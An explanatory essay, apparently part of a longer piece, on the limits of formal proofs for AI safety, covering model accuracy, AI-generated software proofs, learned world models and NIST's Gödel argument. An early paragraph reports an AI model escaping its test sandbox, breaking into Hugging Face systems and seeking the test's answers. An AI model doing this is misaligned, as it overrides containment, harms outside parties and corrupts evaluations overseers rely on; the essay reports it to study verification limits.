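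More capable systems are also more likely to expose a model's errors. A system that searches widely for ways to reach a goal can find these errors, as the database agent did, whereas a robot that drives towards a wall does not look for them.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It reached the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Suppose someone had proved beforehand that the model could not affect outside computers, using a description in which the sandbox had no connection to them. The proof would have been correct for that description but would not have prevented the break-in.

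### How accurate a model has to be

Both sides accept that the guarantee is conditional on the model. They disagree about whether anyone can build an accurate enough model for the tasks where a guarantee matters most.

To see what "sufficiently accurate" means, let p be the probability of a disaster if the model is right, and q the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall probability of a disaster is at most p + q. If q is 1% and a certificate establishes that p is one in a million, the bound is just over 1%. A better proof could reduce that bound by at most a ten-thousandth of its value, so nearly all further effort should go into the model.

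How accurate the model must be depends heavily on which sentence we want to prove. Suppose an AI system runs a machine that makes DNA to order, and we want to prove that it never makes a sequence containing any of the dangerous sequences on a fixed list. This is a statement about strings of letters, so the model needs no biology. Its main physical assumption, that the machine makes the sequence it receives, is easy to test.

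Proving that nobody will use the machine's products to start an epidemic would require a model that covers biology and the behaviour of customers. A new pathogen may not be on the list, or a customer may order harmless-looking fragments from several companies and join them. The outbreak example shows how quickly uncertainty about such things defeats a proof.

The critics are right about the second requirement, and nothing published by late 2026 comes close to meeting it. But their argument does not apply to the first, which would be a useful barrier even though it does not guarantee safety. How much the 2024 proposal can achieve therefore depends on how many dangerous actions must pass through a point that people can describe this precisely, such as a DNA synthesiser or a valve. An AI system that persuades people to act for it may not need to use any such point.

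### Cheap proofs about software

Software is the most favourable case for formal proof, because much of the world it runs in is also formal. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the only requirement is that the circuit output the correct sum, modulo 256, for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs, the requirement and the model omit nothing relevant. Guarantees about the circuit's temperature or power consumption would need further requirements and a richer model.

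In 2026, AI systems made proofs in such settings much cheaper:

| Subject | Property proved | Length of proof | Machine in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | no solutions in positive whole numbers for powers above 2 | 13 million lines | none |
| 123 open-source libraries | no crash from the tested entry points | about 180 million lines | RISC-V processor with Linux |
| Signal's messaging protocol | secrecy and authentication, among others | about 6.5 million lines | AArch64 processor |

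The first row is from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), which reports that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days. The theorem is about whole numbers, so there is no physical system to compare it with.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work on the libraries with the company Theorem. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it crash, and converted them into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size causes a failure. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

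EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees are limited to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. They still cover more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, far more than any test could cover. But the guaranteed property is only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so an image decoder that returned the wrong picture could satisfy it.

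The choice of processor also matters, because most personal computers have x86 processors and a library compiled for x86 is a different file from the one in the proof. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux and says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proof for Signal rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. Lean, the proof assistant, checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, but it can't check whether the 26,000 lines state the right properties and describe the real processor correctly. People have to judge that by reading them, which is a lot of work, though they are about 250 times shorter than the proof.

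Errors can also occur in software that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

In the 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read and reuse its proof, and that nobody would do this for the long, tedious proofs of programs. Proof assistants have largely resolved this objection, since a machine can check every step. Keles (2026) revives it in a new form in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, arguing that people still have to check the definitions, the model and the prover itself. Reviewers used to examine the few verified systems closely, and even those had bugs. AI now produces far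 more proofs than reviewers can examine that closely. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification services and so have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the Signal figures support it.

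These results matter for learned controllers because a proof about compiled code could show that a program computes the verified network exactly, including its rounding. Such work has already reached robotics software, where *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an almost fully automatic system found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But processors are unusually easy to model compared with pedestrians or crosswinds, because manufacturers design them to follow a written instruction set.

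### Learned world models

A neural network might learn a model of a street from video even if nobody can write one down. Krentsel and colleagues accept that such world models can narrow the model gap, but they argue that this only shifts the burden of empirical validation, because someone now has to compare the learned model with reality. However much detail we add to a model, reasoning inside it cannot show that nothing important is missing.

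Validating a model can take a very large number of trials. If a model fits all of n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/n of cases. To show at that confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases, we would need about three million trials without a failure, under the same conditions as in deployment. A new controller can change those conditions by taking the car into situations that the old one avoided.

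More realistic models can also make proofs harder. In the braking example, verification settled every starting state with the older greyscale image generator, but not with the more faithful colour one.

Moving the burden can still be worthwhile, because engineers who have validated a model of a camera and a road can reuse it for several controllers, as long as each stays within the validated conditions. Krentsel and colleagues argue mainly against the claim that someone could certify that the gaps are closed in an open, changing world. They allow that this is possible for a fixed property in a bounded setting. The 2024 proposal mostly requires something in between, a bound on the model's error for a limited task. Krentsel and colleagues' argument does not exclude such a bound, but it shows that the evidence for it has to come from outside the model.

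### NIST's appeal to Gödel

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026). Apostol Vassilev, a NIST researcher, had made a similar argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to derive limits on how robust AI security and alignment can be. If no fixed set of safeguards can stop every harmful input to a general-purpose system, its operators will have to keep updating the safeguards.

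Gödel's theorem of 1931 concerns axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Gödel represented formulas and proofs as whole numbers and constructed a sentence that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it. If the axioms prove only true sentences, this one must be true but unprovable from them. This does not imply that a particular safety sentence is unprovable.

Gödel's construction needs formulas that can refer to whole numbers of any size. No formula over the real numbers with order, addition and multiplication picks out the whole numbers, because every set of real numbers that a formula can define is a finite union of points and intervals. Gödel's construction therefore does not work there. An algorithm can decide whether any sentence of this arithmetic is true. The robot's safety sentence and property 1 of ACAS Xu belong to an even simpler part of it. A verifier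 may still run out of time on such a sentence, because deciding it can take too much computation.

The same is true of a single answer from a fixed language model, as long as its input has a maximum length and the same input always gives the same output. If the model accepts up to 1,000 symbols from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and the sentence "no input leads to a forbidden output" is true or false in a finite structure. Nobody could try all the inputs, and somebody would have to define "forbidden", but neither problem comes from incompleteness.

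Related limits do apply to broader questions. No algorithm can decide, for every neural network that runs repeatedly without a step limit, whether it is safe. Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But developers do not need such an algorithm. They can deploy only programs they have proved safe, although this means rejecting some safe programs that they have not proved safe.

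Even for whole numbers, a particular sentence can have a proof despite incompleteness. Fermat's Last Theorem is one such sentence, and Claude's proof of it is 13 million lines long.

NIST's practical advice is nevertheless good, and it doesn't depend on Gödel. Engineers retrain controllers and replace parts, and attackers find new ways in, so a complete and correct proof about last year's system may not describe the one running today.
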